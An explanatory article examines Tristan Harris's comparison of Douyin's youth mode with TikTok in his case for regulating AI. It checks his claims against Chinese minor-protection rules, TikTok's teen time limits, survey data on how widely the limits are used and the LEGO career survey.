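# Douyin's youth mode, TikTok abroad, and Tristan Harris's case that competing with China does not require deregulating AI

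## What Harris says about Douyin, TikTok and AI

The Beijing technology company ByteDance created two similar short-video apps, Douyin for mainland China and TikTok for people elsewhere. In both, when a viewer swipes, software picks the next clip based on what that viewer and millions of others have watched. Douyin also has a youth mode, a setting for minors with a daily time limit, hours when it is unavailable, and a selection of educational videos. Tristan Harris, an American critic of the technology industry, has been talking about China's limits on children since at least January 2022. At first he used them to argue that the United States neglects its children online. By 2025 he was using them to argue that the United States can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and still compete with China.

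Harris trained as a computer scientist and started a company called Apture, whose tool let readers of news sites look things up without leaving the page. In The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), a transcript of his interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, he recalls that the publishers who used the tool cared only whether it kept readers on their sites longer. Google bought Apture, and Harris went to work on Gmail. In 2013 he wrote a deck of more than 130 slides about Google's responsibility for its users' attention and sent it to about 50 friends. By the end of the next day, hundreds of colleagues had it open. He stayed on at Google as a design ethicist, and later founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin to campaign for technology that respects human weaknesses. Many people know him from *The Social Dilemma*,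 a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media.

Harris argues against the race argument, which holds that the United States must not slow or regulate AI because China would then get ahead. In *The AI 'Race'*, an episode of the Center's podcast, Harris, Barcay and Raskin give the version they often hear: "What about China? We can't let China get ahead." The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, finds that industry and national security figures use the same reasoning to argue against antitrust and privacy rules and for state support of AI. Harris agrees that the two countries are rivals and that the rivalry matters, but he denies that regulation would make the United States lose.

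### 2022: forty minutes, spinach and opium

In January 2022 Harris told the broadcaster Megyn Kelly about China's limits on children's screen time. According to *Our Kids Are Being Harmed by Social Media*, her show's write-up of the interview, he put the limit at "40 minutes a day and only on the weekends", with a shutdown at 10pm. He gave no age there and made no claim about what Chinese children watch. It is unclear which product he meant; in later interviews he applied the weekend rule to video games.

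The Center for Humane Technology gave a fuller version on 8 September 2022 with its podcast episode *Addressing the TikTok Threat*. The episode notes describe a "healthier" app in China than the one for export. Children under 14 get 40 minutes a day, the app is open only from 6am to 10pm, and the content is educational. But the episode's main concern was security. Harris and Raskin asked listeners to imagine the Soviet Union shaping television across the Western world during the Cold War. They worried about the data TikTok gathers on Americans and the power to promote some opinions and bury others. In their account, the Chinese government has influence over TikTok but does not control it, and its interests often conflict with ByteDance's.

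Harris made his famous comparison of Douyin and TikTok in November 2022, when Bill Whitaker interviewed him for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Most of the segment dealt with how social networks reward anger, and Douyin came up as Harris described the competition for attention. According to CBS News' *Industry ethicist*, he said that Douyin shows users under 14 science experiments to try at home, museum exhibits, and patriotic and educational videos, and limits them to 40 minutes a day. He added that "they don't ship that version of TikTok to the rest of the world." In his words, China gets "a spinach version of TikTok" and everybody else gets "the opium version".

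Readers can check Harris's claims about the age, the content and the minutes against Douyin's rules. His spinach and opium line also suggests a motive, but he hedged it by saying it was "almost like they recognize" what technology does to a child's development. He did not say who "they" were. On the page for the short CBS News clip *TikTok in China versus the United States*, an editor put ByteDance's name into the quotation in square brackets. On 9 November, The Washington Times (2022) reported Harris as saying that TikTok's parent company seeks to get American children hooked on an unsafe product, a much stronger claim than he had made to Whitaker.

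After the metaphor, Harris cited a survey of children's career hopes in the two countries and said it showed where each society was heading. TikTok replied to the programme that American users also have tools for limiting their screen time, and CBS pointed out that those tools are voluntary. Nobody in the published text mentions regulating AI. The programme aired some weeks before ChatGPT was released.

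### 2023: "aren't we just going to lose to China?"

Harris and Raskin turned to AI in a talk to technologists and decision-makers at a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. They gave it before OpenAI launched GPT-4, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). They called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because a feed is a simple AI that predicts what will keep someone scrolling. Harris said that humanity lost that encounter and that large language models were the second.

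TikTok comes up in the talk as a feed that hooks people and as a security threat. Harris imagined the Chinese Communist Party giving every American a filter that made them sound like Joe Biden or Donald Trump, until public life became incoherent. In the full transcript from The Singju Post, neither speaker mentions Douyin or compares what Chinese and American children watch.

The talk contains Harris's first worked-out reply to the race argument. Near the end, he raised the objection himself: if America slows the public release of AI, "aren't we just going to lose to China?" He answered that unregulated social media had left American society incoherent, and that a democracy cannot work in an incoherent culture. Deploying AI recklessly, he argued, would do the same damage again and so give China the advantage.

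Harris and Raskin supported this with three practical points. They had heard that the Chinese government considered large language models unsafe and kept them from the public because it could not stop the models from mentioning Tiananmen Square. They also argued that Chinese developers were following American ones closely, so each public release of an American model helped them. Raskin's example was a Facebook model that had leaked onto the internet within days. Finally, they argued that American export controls on chips were already slowing China down. The first point was soon out of date. By 2025, Harris himself was describing how China was putting DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, into the messaging app WeChat.

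Harris's 2023 proposal was also modest. He wanted companies to slow the public deployment of AI models, but he said explicitly that research could continue as fast as possible. That way, the United States would keep its research lead and delay only the use of the results in products such as Snapchat.

Harris discussed both Douyin and the AI race in an August 2023 interview with the radio host Hugh Hewitt. When Hewitt asked how much of a threat China posed, Harris answered by talking about TikTok. He said he had not believed the story about Douyin until a Chinese entrepreneur opened the app in front of him at a conference (Hewitt, 2023, *Technologist Tristan Harris On “The Social Dilemma,” “The A.I. Dilemma”*). The man's feed showed patriotic videos, financial advice, news of Nobel prizes and reasons to care about quantum physics. Harris now used the term "digital fentanyl" instead of his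 earlier "opium".

This claim goes well beyond the one on *60 Minutes*. The entrepreneur was an adult and presumably did not have youth mode on, yet Harris treated his feed as typical of what Douyin shows Chinese users. One person's feed is weak evidence for that, because the app bases its recommendations on what each user watches, and someone who runs a technology company may well watch videos about physics.

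Harris was more exact about motive than before, however. He rejected the idea that the Communist Party had invented TikTok as part of a plan to make the West stupid. "Not at all," he told Hewitt. He said that ruthless and capable entrepreneurs had built a successful app, which China then regulated at home. He imagined China answering American complaints by saying that the United States and Europe were responsible for regulating TikTok for themselves. In this version, the contrast is between a government that acted and one that did not. He still thought it foolish to let an app under the Party's influence fill hours of a child's day, and he repeated the Soviet comparison, this time with *Sesame Street*.

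When the conversation moved from Douyin to AI, Harris told Hewitt that the race is to get the benefits of AI without the catastrophic risks, and that deploying it carelessly would be like competing to hand out plutonium. He added that Chinese hackers could probably steal whatever the American laboratories built, so racing faster might only give China a more powerful system sooner. He favoured limits on chip sales to China and international controls of some kind. He did not yet argue that China's handling of Douyin shows how to handle AI.

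### 2025 and 2026: Douyin joins the case for regulating AI

By autumn 2025 Harris was treating the race argument as the main obstacle to any rules. When the political scientist Ian Bremmer asked him what could plausibly limit the harm from AI, he replied that everything starts with "reframing what that race is". Bremmer's company, GZERO Media (2025), released a clip of the interview on 28 October, and one line spread widely: "We beat China to social media." Harris said that this "made us radically weaker" and concluded that the contest is over who applies and governs a technology better.

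In the full transcript of GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*, Harris says he wants AI in factories, medicine and science, and wants the American military to keep up with China's. He objects to putting chatbots in front of the whole population, including children, while companies are under pressure to cut corners on safety. He asks for liability laws, limits on AI companions for children (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) and protection for whistleblowers. He does not mention Douyin here either.

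Harris links Douyin and TikTok to AI most clearly in a conversation with the writer Tobias Rose-Stockwell for Rose-Stockwell's podcast, *Into the Machine*. The Center for Humane Technology re-released it on its own podcast on 13 November 2025 as episode 120, *Feed Drop* (2025). StationLM's *Feed Drop* (2025) is a machine-made transcript that omits the speakers' names and spells Douyin "Doyen", but Harris's part in the main argument is easy to recognise.

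Harris says the United States is not regulating AI mainly because of the belief that any delay lets China build something more advanced. So it matters what competing with China means. Drawing on a *New York Times* article by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, he says that China is putting useful AI into payments, hospitals and factories to raise the output of its whole economy, rather than trying to build a "super-intelligent god in a box".

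Harris then lists China's restrictions. During final exam week, Chinese AI services switch off the feature that lets students photograph a question and get the answer. Social media has had closing hours, from 10pm to 7am as he understands it (he had told Hewitt 10:30pm to 6:30am). Children may play video games for 40 minutes on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. He says China has "a digital spinach version of TikTok" while Americans get the fentanyl. He repeats that he does not think this is deliberate poisoning, and says the Chinese simply regulate and think about what they are doing. Someone, apparently Rose-Stockwell, doubts this and calls the release of TikTok in America "pretty clearly strategic".

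Harris gives Douyin two or three sentences, as one of several examples. All of them limit how young people use a product, not what a company may build. He generalizes from them that the country that wins is the one that is better at "consciously governing" how AI enters its society. He contrasts this with the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT, and whose family's lawsuit the Center had assisted. Harris says that if America gets to that kind of product first, it has beaten China to nothing worth having, and that "we're in a race to get it right."

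The conversation also covers the awkward point that the best available example of restraint comes from the Chinese Communist Party. Harris does not recommend the Party's methods. He argues that authoritarian states have deliberately used technology to strengthen their own system, while democracies have let companies profit from addiction and division. He thinks democracies should be as deliberate in using technology to support their own values, including free speech. His list of measures has grown since the interview with Bremmer and now includes mandatory testing, transparency requirements and a minimal agreement with China on the worst dangers, because the race is international and "you can't have a national answer to an international problem".

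Two weeks later, on 27 November, Bartlett challenged a weak point in Harris's argument, suggesting that a country must build artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any mental work a person can, before it can govern it well. "Well, or you don't," Harris replied, according to The Singju Post's transcript, and he pointed again to China's practical uses of AI. He also argued that people who fear China will build "it" if America stops have changed what "it" means. Nobody yet knows how to control the systems now under development, he said, so China would be building uncontrollable AI too, which a ruling party that cares about control above all else should not want. He therefore called for the leading powers to agree to pause, slow down or set red lines, a much larger request than the 2023 one to delay product launches.

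Harris continued to test his assumptions about China. On 18 December he interviewed two specialists, Matt Sheehan and Selina Xu, for the Center for Humane Technology's episode *America and China Are Racing to Different AI Futures* (2025). Xu had written the *New York Times* article with Schmidt. They discussed whether the two countries are in the same race.

In his 2026 interviews, Harris makes the same argument and adds Chinese rules about AI itself. In March he opened a conversation with Nate Hagens, in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), by joking that the Center had shut down because the United States and China had signed an agreement on AI and solved everything. He has been asking for a US–China agreement. He made a longer comparison of the two countries on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, in an episode that Shortform's *AI Expert Warns* (2026) dates to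 2 April. The machine-written summary in StationLM's *AI Expert Warns* lists the 40 minutes for under-14s, the exam-week shutdowns and Chinese bans on humanlike AI, and contrasts them with minimal guardrails in America. It describes the 40 minutes as a limit on smartphones rather than on Douyin.

Harris concludes that the United States and China are racing to govern powerful technology well, and that releasing AI without safeguards would weaken America as unregulated social media already has. He thinks the country can regulate social media and AI without giving up the race, and that regulating them is how it would win.

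## How Douyin's youth mode works and how far it reaches

The 40-minute limit that Harris described on *60 Minutes* became automatic for some children on 18 September 2021. Douyin had already offered it for more than two years, but only as a setting that parents could turn on.

### From a parental setting to an automatic one

Douyin introduced some optional controls in 2018, according to Fox Business' *TikTok maker caps screen time for youths in China*. On 28 March 2019 it launched a full "teenager mode" alongside two other short-video apps, Kuaishou and Huoshan, at the request of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. According to Shen's *TikTok and Kuaishou now have a mode to restrict video-addicted kids*, a parent turned the mode on by setting a password. The mode limited the child to 40 minutes a day and blocked the app between 10pm and 6am. The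 child also could not send gifts to performers, move money in or out of the account, or start a livestream.

The first time someone opened one of these apps each day, they saw a pop-up with the option to turn the mode on. The apps also tested turning it on without asking the user. According to China Daily's *短视频平台试点“青少年模式”* (2019), they used location data and viewing behaviour to guess which users were "left-behind children", whose parents have left the countryside to work in cities. Zou (2019) reported in *Teens given a choice of healthy online viewing* that 21 video platforms had a similar system by the end of May 2019.

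In September 2021 Douyin made youth mode automatic for users under 14 who had passed real-name verification, which links an account to a person's official identity and age. ByteDance asked parents to register children under the children's own names, according to Sixth Tone's *Douyin, China’s TikTok, Limits Young Users to 40 Minutes a Day*. The request mattered because Douyin could not apply the rule to children it did not know about.

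China's revised Law on the Protection of Minors had required video apps to offer time controls since June 2021, but it did not specify how many minutes to allow. Ng noted in *ByteDance caps screen time for young Douyin viewers* that regulators had not ordered short-video platforms to cap children's viewing. Douyin therefore made the 40-minute limit compulsory on its own initiative, though the figure came from the CAC's 2019 pilot. Its main rival, Kuaishou, offered the same limits but left them voluntary.

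In youth mode, a child can swipe up and down through videos but cannot interact with them or with other users, and cannot leave the mode without help, according to RADII's *TikTok Maker ByteDance Limits Screen Time for Young Users* (2021). ByteDance wrote that it was "more strict with teenagers," in Tubefilter's translation. It promised science experiments, museum and gallery exhibitions, Chinese scenery and explanations of history.

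The mode may have gained features since then. Legal Daily's *内容低幼,功能简配!孩子上网不爱看未成年人模式该咋办*, an investigation from early 2025, describes an unnamed short-video platform that, like Douyin, forces verified under-14s into a restricted mode. Children can search within the approved collection, and the videos vary with the age selected.

ByteDance also built a separate educational video app called Xiao Qu Xing, or "Little Fun Star". Feng reports in *Chinese version of TikTok limits kids under 14 to 40 minutes* that the app's default limit was 30 minutes on weekdays, and that parents could set it from 15 to 40 minutes. Ng pointed out that a child with both apps could have double the screen time.

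### Three children on Douyin

Everything Harris describes applies to a 12-year-old with a verified account. Youth mode turns on automatically, the app shuts off after 40 minutes and is unavailable overnight, and the child sees only selected videos.

The main gap in the youth mode rule is that a child can use Douyin through a parent's account. Douyin then has an adult's identity on file and shows the ordinary feed, unless the parent turns on youth mode by hand. Tubefilter reported that Douyin requires users under 18 to verify their identity with a parent's permission, but that requirement does little when the app treats the child as an adult. One Chinese commenter, quoted by RADII in 2021, thought that most under-14s were using Douyin on their parents' phones anyway, though this was only a guess by a member of the public.

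A 15-year-old whose age Douyin has verified is too old for youth mode to turn on automatically, and sees the ordinary feed with no 40-minute cap unless somebody turns the mode on. Chinese law still bars anyone under 16 from holding an account to host livestreams, according to Ungovr's *China*, a summary of the rules reviewed in July 2026. Platforms must also limit what minors spend.

| | Verified 12-year-old | 12-year-old on a parent's account | Verified 15-year-old |
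|---|---|---|---|
| Youth mode | Automatic, and the child cannot leave alone | Off unless someone turns it on | Off unless someone turns it on |
| Daily limit | 40 minutes | None by default | None by default |
| Closed from 10pm to 6am | Yes | Not by default | Not by default |
| Videos | Selected for children | The parent's ordinary feed | Ordinary feed |
| Hosting a livestream | Illegal | Illegal, but the account looks like an adult's | Illegal until 16 |

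### The national rules that followed

Since 2021 the Chinese government has tried to replace the separate youth modes of many apps with one "minor mode" that covers the whole phone. The CAC published a draft on 2 August 2023, which AppInChina has translated as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Development of Minor Mode on the Mobile Internet* (2023). The draft's daily limits applied to the phone rather than to each app:

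- 40 minutes for children under 8
- one hour from 8 to 16
- two hours from 16 to 18

These were default settings, and parents could grant exemptions. Emergency services, registered online classes and suitable tools such as calculators did not count towards the total. The phone would prompt the user to rest after 30 minutes of continuous use and close most apps from 10pm to 6am. A child would need a parent's approval to leave the mode, but using it was optional. The owner of a new phone could decline it at first start-up and receive no more reminders.

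The draft also sorted content by age. Children under 3 would get songs and early learning as audio only, to keep them away from the screen. Children from age 8 would get general knowledge and life skills, along with some entertainment "of positive guidance". App companies were to fill the collection with material that promotes socialist values and cultivates patriotism.

Binding rules followed in the State Council's *未成年人网络保护条例* (2023), the regulations on protecting minors online, which took effect on 1 January 2024. Article 43 requires companies that run games, livestreams, video or social networks to provide a minor mode and give parents tools to manage time, permissions and spending. Article 42 forbids them to offer minors products that induce addiction. A company that breaks either article forfeits its illegal earnings and faces a fine of up to ten times that amount. If it refuses to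 change, the authorities can close it down.

The regulations do not specify a time limit in minutes, and no article requires children to use the mode. Article 31 requires platforms to obtain a minor's real identity before letting the child post or send messages, but it does not mention children who only watch, so much of the identity problem remains. The rule for games is stricter. Article 46 requires game companies to check identities through a unified national system.

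The CAC issued the final minor mode guidelines in November 2024 (Xinhua, 2024). In a question-and-answer session published by the CAC's news channel, an official said that the guidelines recommend a default daily time limit for each age group, and that parents can change both the limit and the permitted hours. The official stressed that these limits were neither uniform nor compulsory. A technical standard followed on 2 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guideline on technical requirements*.

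China's mobile internet mode for minors launched on 29 April 2025. Participating phone makers included Honor, OPPO, Vivo and Xiaomi, and participating apps included Douyin, WeChat and Weibo, according to MLex's *China officially unveil mobile Internet mode for minors* (2025). A parent can now turn the mode on once for the whole phone, and the participating apps switch with it. This helps when a child borrows a parent's phone, provided the parent turns the mode on first.

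*China’s “Minor Mode”* (2025), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, finds the scheme less restrictive in some ways than the social media bans some democracies have adopted, because it leaves the settings to parents. ITIF objects to the scheme's political content requirements and the underlying censorship, but recommends a similar opt-in child setting for American phones.

The changes in 2026 mostly concern content. In January regulators defined four categories of online material that may affect minors' health, according to China Services Info's *China's cyberspace regulators announce measures for protection of minors*. The 2024 regulations had restricted such material but left its definition for later. In February two central government bodies called for sensible time limits and more good content in the minor mode, but did not make the mode compulsory. Ungovr's July summary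 lists fixed permitted hours only for games.

Douyin's rule for verified under-14s is stricter than the national scheme. A verified 12-year-old gets 40 minutes a day on Douyin, whether or not a parent has chosen any setting. Under the 2023 draft, the same child would have had an hour a day on the phone by default, which a parent could have extended.

### How many children use these modes

China has 193 million children online, according to CNNIC's *第5次全国未成年人互联网使用情况调查报告* (2023), an official survey of 31,688 minors and 11,624 parents. Most of these children do not regularly use a restricted mode.

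The most recent figures come from *移动互联网未成年人模式发展定位、存在问题与创新路径* (Fang, Wu and Yang, 2026), a Beijing Normal University analysis of a 2025 survey. In the survey, 9.7% of minors said they always used minor mode, 14.2% said they often did, and 48.3% had never used it or did not know about it. Among parents, 27% often turned it on. The paper gives no sample size. Its figures cover minors of all ages and every app, so they do not show what share of under-14s on Douyin are in its youth mode. That share could be higher, since verified children enter the mode automatically.

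Tong (2024), in *县域未成年人网络消费调研报告*, found similar resistance in county towns and villages. Tong, a 17-year-old school student, collected 1,108 questionnaires in four provinces and asked teachers to leave the room so that pupils would answer freely. The sample was not random, and about 95% of the respondents were 12 or older. Some 41.5% had used a youth mode, and 42.5% complained of too many restrictions. On weekends and holidays, 42% watched short videos for more than three hours a day. Tong's interviews help explain the resistance. One boy resented getting only 40 minutes a day when he was finally on holiday, and a girl called the content extremely stupid.

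The pupils also used Kuaishou far more than Douyin (83% against 55%), so Douyin's automatic rule would not have covered much of what they watched, even if it had worked perfectly.

Older children have particular reason to avoid the modes. A middle-school pupil in Tianjin showed Legal Daily's reporter a short-video app that offered her nursery songs, cartoons for small children and basic arithmetic. Parents complained that 6-year-olds and 16-year-olds got the same version. Fang and colleagues found that children go online mainly for fun and company, while the modes give them lessons and turn off the social features.

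Fang and colleagues note that children can get around youth mode through guest access, second accounts or borrowed devices, and that most platforms still rely on the age a user types in or on a phone number. A father in Ningbo told Legal Daily that his son had bought an adult's identity details online and used them to turn off the restrictions on his tablet. The reporter also tested a social app and could switch accounts with one tap, which removed the restricted mode if the new account belonged to an adult.

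Tong's figures on borrowed identities concern games. Of the 1,108 pupils, 849 (77%) played under someone else's identity, usually a parent's. Many had tricked their parents into it. One pupil entered a parent's name and identity number in advance, then held up the phone and said the school needed a face scan for a questionnaire. Of the 81 interviewees who had used a relative's identity, 72 said the relative did not know.

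### Whether the limits reduce screen time

Direct evidence on this is thin. Three of the academic studies that Fang and colleagues review examine what makes children or parents willing to use a youth mode, and the others cover topics such as children's rights, platforms' duties and content. Zhou Xuan, for example, surveyed young people about Douyin's mode and found that they were more willing to use it if they thought it was fun and people around them approved. That finding may help Douyin improve the mode, but the survey did not measure whether children in it watch less or move to another account or app when their 40 minutes run out.

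Researchers know more about China's limits on gaming. A 2023 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by David Zendle and colleagues examined records of more than 7 billion hours of play. It found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell after a 2019 rule limited minors to 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. The records did not separate children from adults, so the adults' hours could have hidden a fall among children. The study is also only indirect evidence about Douyin, because it covers games under a looser rule than the current one.

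In 2021 the government tightened the gaming rule to one hour, from 8pm to 9pm, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, which normally allows three hours a week. According to Wong, in *Short-form video addiction is undermining US society and power*, the share of young people playing more than that fell from 37.2% in 2021 to 24.9% in a 2024 government report.

Companies' own figures need more caution. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.2% of playing time on its domestic games in 2024. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that compulsory limits work, but a child playing under a grandmother's identity would normally be counted as an adult. In the 2025 survey, 22% of minors said there were many ways around the gaming limits, while 54.7% said the limits had made them play less or spend more carefully.

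These results suggest that compulsory limits restrain some children but that many others get around them. Children probably get around Douyin's youth mode more often than the gaming rule, because they can watch videos without passing the national identity check that games require.

### How accurate Harris's description is

On *60 Minutes*, Harris correctly said that Douyin's youth-mode rule covers users under 14, but he left out that it applies automatically only to those with real-name verification.

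Harris is right that Douyin's limit is 40 minutes a day, but he has been less careful with the related rules. The closing hours he gave in 2023 and 2025 are each slightly off, and the gaming rule allows an hour a day, not 40 minutes. The smartphone limit in the summary of his *Modern Wisdom* interview resembles one that the CAC proposed in 2023, but that proposal applied only to children under 8, and parents could change the default.

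The science experiments, museum exhibits and educational videos Harris describes all match ByteDance's announcement. Its 2021 list doesn't include patriotic videos, but national policy encourages them, so Harris is probably right about those too. His comparison of the selected videos to spinach is fair, and a number of Chinese teenagers would agree with it.

Harris is right that Douyin has a "spinach version", its youth mode, but he overstates its reach. Most people in China, including many of the children it was meant for, do not watch it. Youth mode is one setting within Douyin and is compulsory only for verified children under 14. Adults, older teenagers and any child using a parent's unlocked phone get the ordinary feed by default.

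## Whether TikTok abroad is the unrestricted version, and why the apps differ

TikTok has time limits and children's settings, so the "opium version" has restrictions too. They are looser than Douyin's for young children, but a 15-year-old faces more restrictions on TikTok than on Douyin.

### What TikTok gives children

American children under 13 cannot open a standard TikTok account. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that they can use a separate service, TikTok for Younger Users, which the company says has strict content guardrails. Michigan Public (2023) reported that these children get 60 minutes a day and that a parent can add half an hour with a passcode.

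On 1 March 2023 TikTok announced a default daily limit of 60 minutes for every account belonging to someone under 18. When the hour is up, teenagers must enter a passcode to keep watching, which TikTok calls making "an active decision" in *New features for teens and families on TikTok* (Keenan, 2023). They can also turn the limit off at any time, according to an archived TikTok help page, *Screen time*. If they do and then watch for more than 100 minutes in a day, the app prompts them to set their own limit.

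The limit becomes hard to pass only if a parent sets it through Family Pairing, which links the parent's account to the teenager's. The teenager then needs the parent's passcode, as Presser (2025) explains in *New ways we're supporting parents and helping teens build balanced digital habits*. Parents can also block the app at hours they choose.

TikTok stays open to teenagers at night, but it sends no push notifications after 9pm to users aged 13 to 15, or after 10pm to those aged 16 and 17. Since March 2025 it has interrupted the feeds of under-16s after 10pm with a full-screen prompt that plays calming music. A child who keeps watching gets a second prompt that is harder to dismiss. The company later added a meditation exercise, which it turned on by default for teenagers (TikTok, 2025).

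TikTok also has a separate feed of science, technology, engineering and mathematics videos, which it turned on by default in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland (TikTok, 2024). TikTok reports that a quarter of teenagers worldwide visit this feed each week. They can return to the main feed at any time.

| | Douyin | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| 12-year-old, age known | 40 minutes; cannot leave youth mode alone | In the US, a separate service with 60 minutes, or 90 with a parent's passcode |
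| 15-year-old, age known | No default limit | 60 minutes, then the teenager enters a passcode |
| Night | Closed 10pm to 6am for verified under-14s | Open, with reminders after 10pm for under-16s |
| Educational videos | All that youth mode shows | A separate, optional feed |
| Minimum age to host a livestream | 16 | 18 |

Both apps' restrictions for minors depend on the company knowing a child's age. Children can avoid Douyin's by using a parent's account and TikTok's by entering a false birthday. Kentucky's attorney general alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that TikTok told moderators to ignore reports of underage users unless the account gave an age under 13. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 over its handling of younger children's data.

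The apps are much more alike for adults. Ordinary Douyin is also an endless, personalised entertainment feed that earns more the longer people watch, and it is available at all hours. If it were mostly science experiments and museum tours, Chinese regulators would have had little reason to ask for a youth mode. Harris is therefore comparing Douyin's youth mode with TikTok's general feed.

### How much the one-hour default changes

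TikTok's default time limit hardly reduced viewing in the only test whose results are public, and those results came out by accident. Fourteen state attorneys general had investigated TikTok for more than two years, and in October 2024 states sued it in separate cases with much of the evidence blacked out. Kentucky's redactions were faulty, and reporters at Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages by copying and pasting the hidden text.

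According to the complaint, teenagers spent around 108.5 minutes a day on TikTok before the company introduced the prompt and roughly 107 minutes with it, a fall of about 1.4%. Allyn and colleagues at NPR, Louisville Public Media (2024) and ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* all give the same figures. All three rely on the complaint, so the matching figures confirm what Kentucky alleged but are not evidence of the quality of TikTok's experiment. The reports don't give the experiment's sample size, length or country, and a judge has since sealed the complaint. TikTok's spokesman said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context.

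The average doesn't show how the limit affected individual teenagers. One who watches for half an hour never sees the prompt, and a few heavy users may have cut back sharply. Still, teenagers with a one-hour "limit" averaged close to two hours a day.

TikTok apparently had not aimed for much more. Kentucky alleges that the company judged the tool by three measures, none of which was screen time, ABC News reported. The first was whether press coverage made people trust TikTok more. TikTok planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok noted in another internal document that minors lack the executive function to control their screen time, yet it let them hold the passcode.

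European regulators have reached a similar view. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes the time tools as "easy to dismiss". The Commission also doubts that parental controls work well, because parents need time and skill to set them up. It examined TikTok's internal data and published research, but its findings are preliminary and TikTok may yet overturn them.

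Douyin's rule for young children is clearly stricter than TikTok's. But nobody has published a comparable before-and-after figure for Douyin's youth mode, so we don't know how many more minutes the mode cuts from children's use.

### Rules and owners in 2026

When Harris spoke to *60 Minutes* in 2022, he could fairly contrast China with nearly every other country, but others have since begun restricting children's use of social media. Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms in December 2025. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) reports that by October 2026 seven countries had put some kind of ban into effect and more than 60 were formally exploring restrictions. Britain announced in June that it planned to keep under-16s off apps including TikTok (ABC News, *The UK is banning children's social media use*, 2026).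 The European Union has a proposal to ban social media for children under 13 and restrict it for those under 15.

An Australian 12-year-old now faces a stricter rule than a Chinese one, who may still watch Douyin for 40 minutes a day, but many Australian children still use the restricted platforms. Australia's online safety regulator surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but 81.5% had used such a platform in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). Many were apparently watching without their own account, much as Chinese children do on a parent's phone. Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16 accounts* that the regulator is investigating whether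 TikTok, Meta, YouTube and Snapchat are complying.

The EU is also challenging the design of TikTok's feed. After the February findings, the Commission issued preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on "rabbit holes" in November, as Isola (2026) recounts in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* A rabbit hole is a series of similar videos, about sadness or body image for instance, that the software keeps recommending because the viewer watched the last one. The Commission's suggested changes include switching off infinite scroll over time and imposing effective breaks, including at night. These changes would make TikTok more like youth mode, and they would apply to adults too.

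In the United States, the largest change to TikTok has been its ownership. A joint venture with a seven-member board took over the American business in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *TikTok US is finally a done deal* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, so most of the business now belongs to other investors. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, Fortune (2026) reported, and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold another 30.1%, according to TechInformed.

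In an autumn 2025 survey, 68% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used TikTok and 21% were on it "almost constantly", according to Pew Research Center's *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026).

### The astronaut survey

On *60 Minutes*, Harris cited a survey in which American children most wanted to be influencers and Chinese children most wanted to be astronauts.

The survey is real. Harris Poll, a polling firm unrelated to Tristan Harris, ran it online for the toy company LEGO to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the first Moon landing. According to the LEGO Group, it questioned 1,000 children aged 8 to 12 in each of China, the United States and Britain between 30 May and 8 June 2019. Parents recruited the children, and the company says they were not a random sample of the whole population.

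The children chose from five jobs. Jones (2019), in *UK children would rather grow up to be YouTubers*, gives the results, with the American and British children combined:

| Job | US and UK | China |
|---|---|---|
| Vlogger or YouTuber | 30% | 18% |
| Teacher | 25% | 52% |
| Professional athlete | 21% | 37% |
| Musician | 18% | 47% |
| Astronaut | 11% | 56% |

Harris had the order right, but the percentages are hard to compare. Statista notes that children could pick up to three jobs. The percentages add up to 210% for China and 105% for the other two countries, so the Chinese children picked about twice as many jobs each. As a share of all picks, astronaut gets about 27% in China and 10% in the other two countries, while vlogger gets about 9% and 29%. The gap is still large, but for astronauts it is about 2.7 to one instead of five to one.

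The dates are a bigger problem. Harris Poll finished its interviews in June 2019, more than two years before Douyin made the 40-minute limit automatic in September 2021. Even the optional mode was only about two months old when the interviews began. The automatic limit therefore cannot explain why Chinese children wanted to go to space.

The difference could also have other explanations. China's space programme was growing, and 95% of Chinese children in the same survey wanted to go to space themselves, compared with 68% of American children. One of the five options also named YouTube, which is blocked in mainland China. To learn whether the limits changed children's ambitions, a researcher would need to ask the same question before and after 2021, and preferably compare children just under 14 with those just over 14.

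### Why the apps differ

On *60 Minutes*, Harris pointed out that the rest of the world does not get the Chinese version, then said it was "almost like they recognize" what technology does to children. He was making a claim about what "they" know and suggesting that the difference between the versions is intentional.

There is decent evidence that people at TikTok knew the app could harm children. The Kentucky complaint quotes company research linking compulsive use to anxiety and to losses of memory and empathy. One executive warned colleagues that the algorithm's pull could deprive children of other opportunities, naming sleep, eating, moving around the room and "looking at someone in the eyes". That knowledge alone does not show a plan to weaken foreigners, because a company can know that its product harms children and keep selling it for the money, as tobacco companies did.

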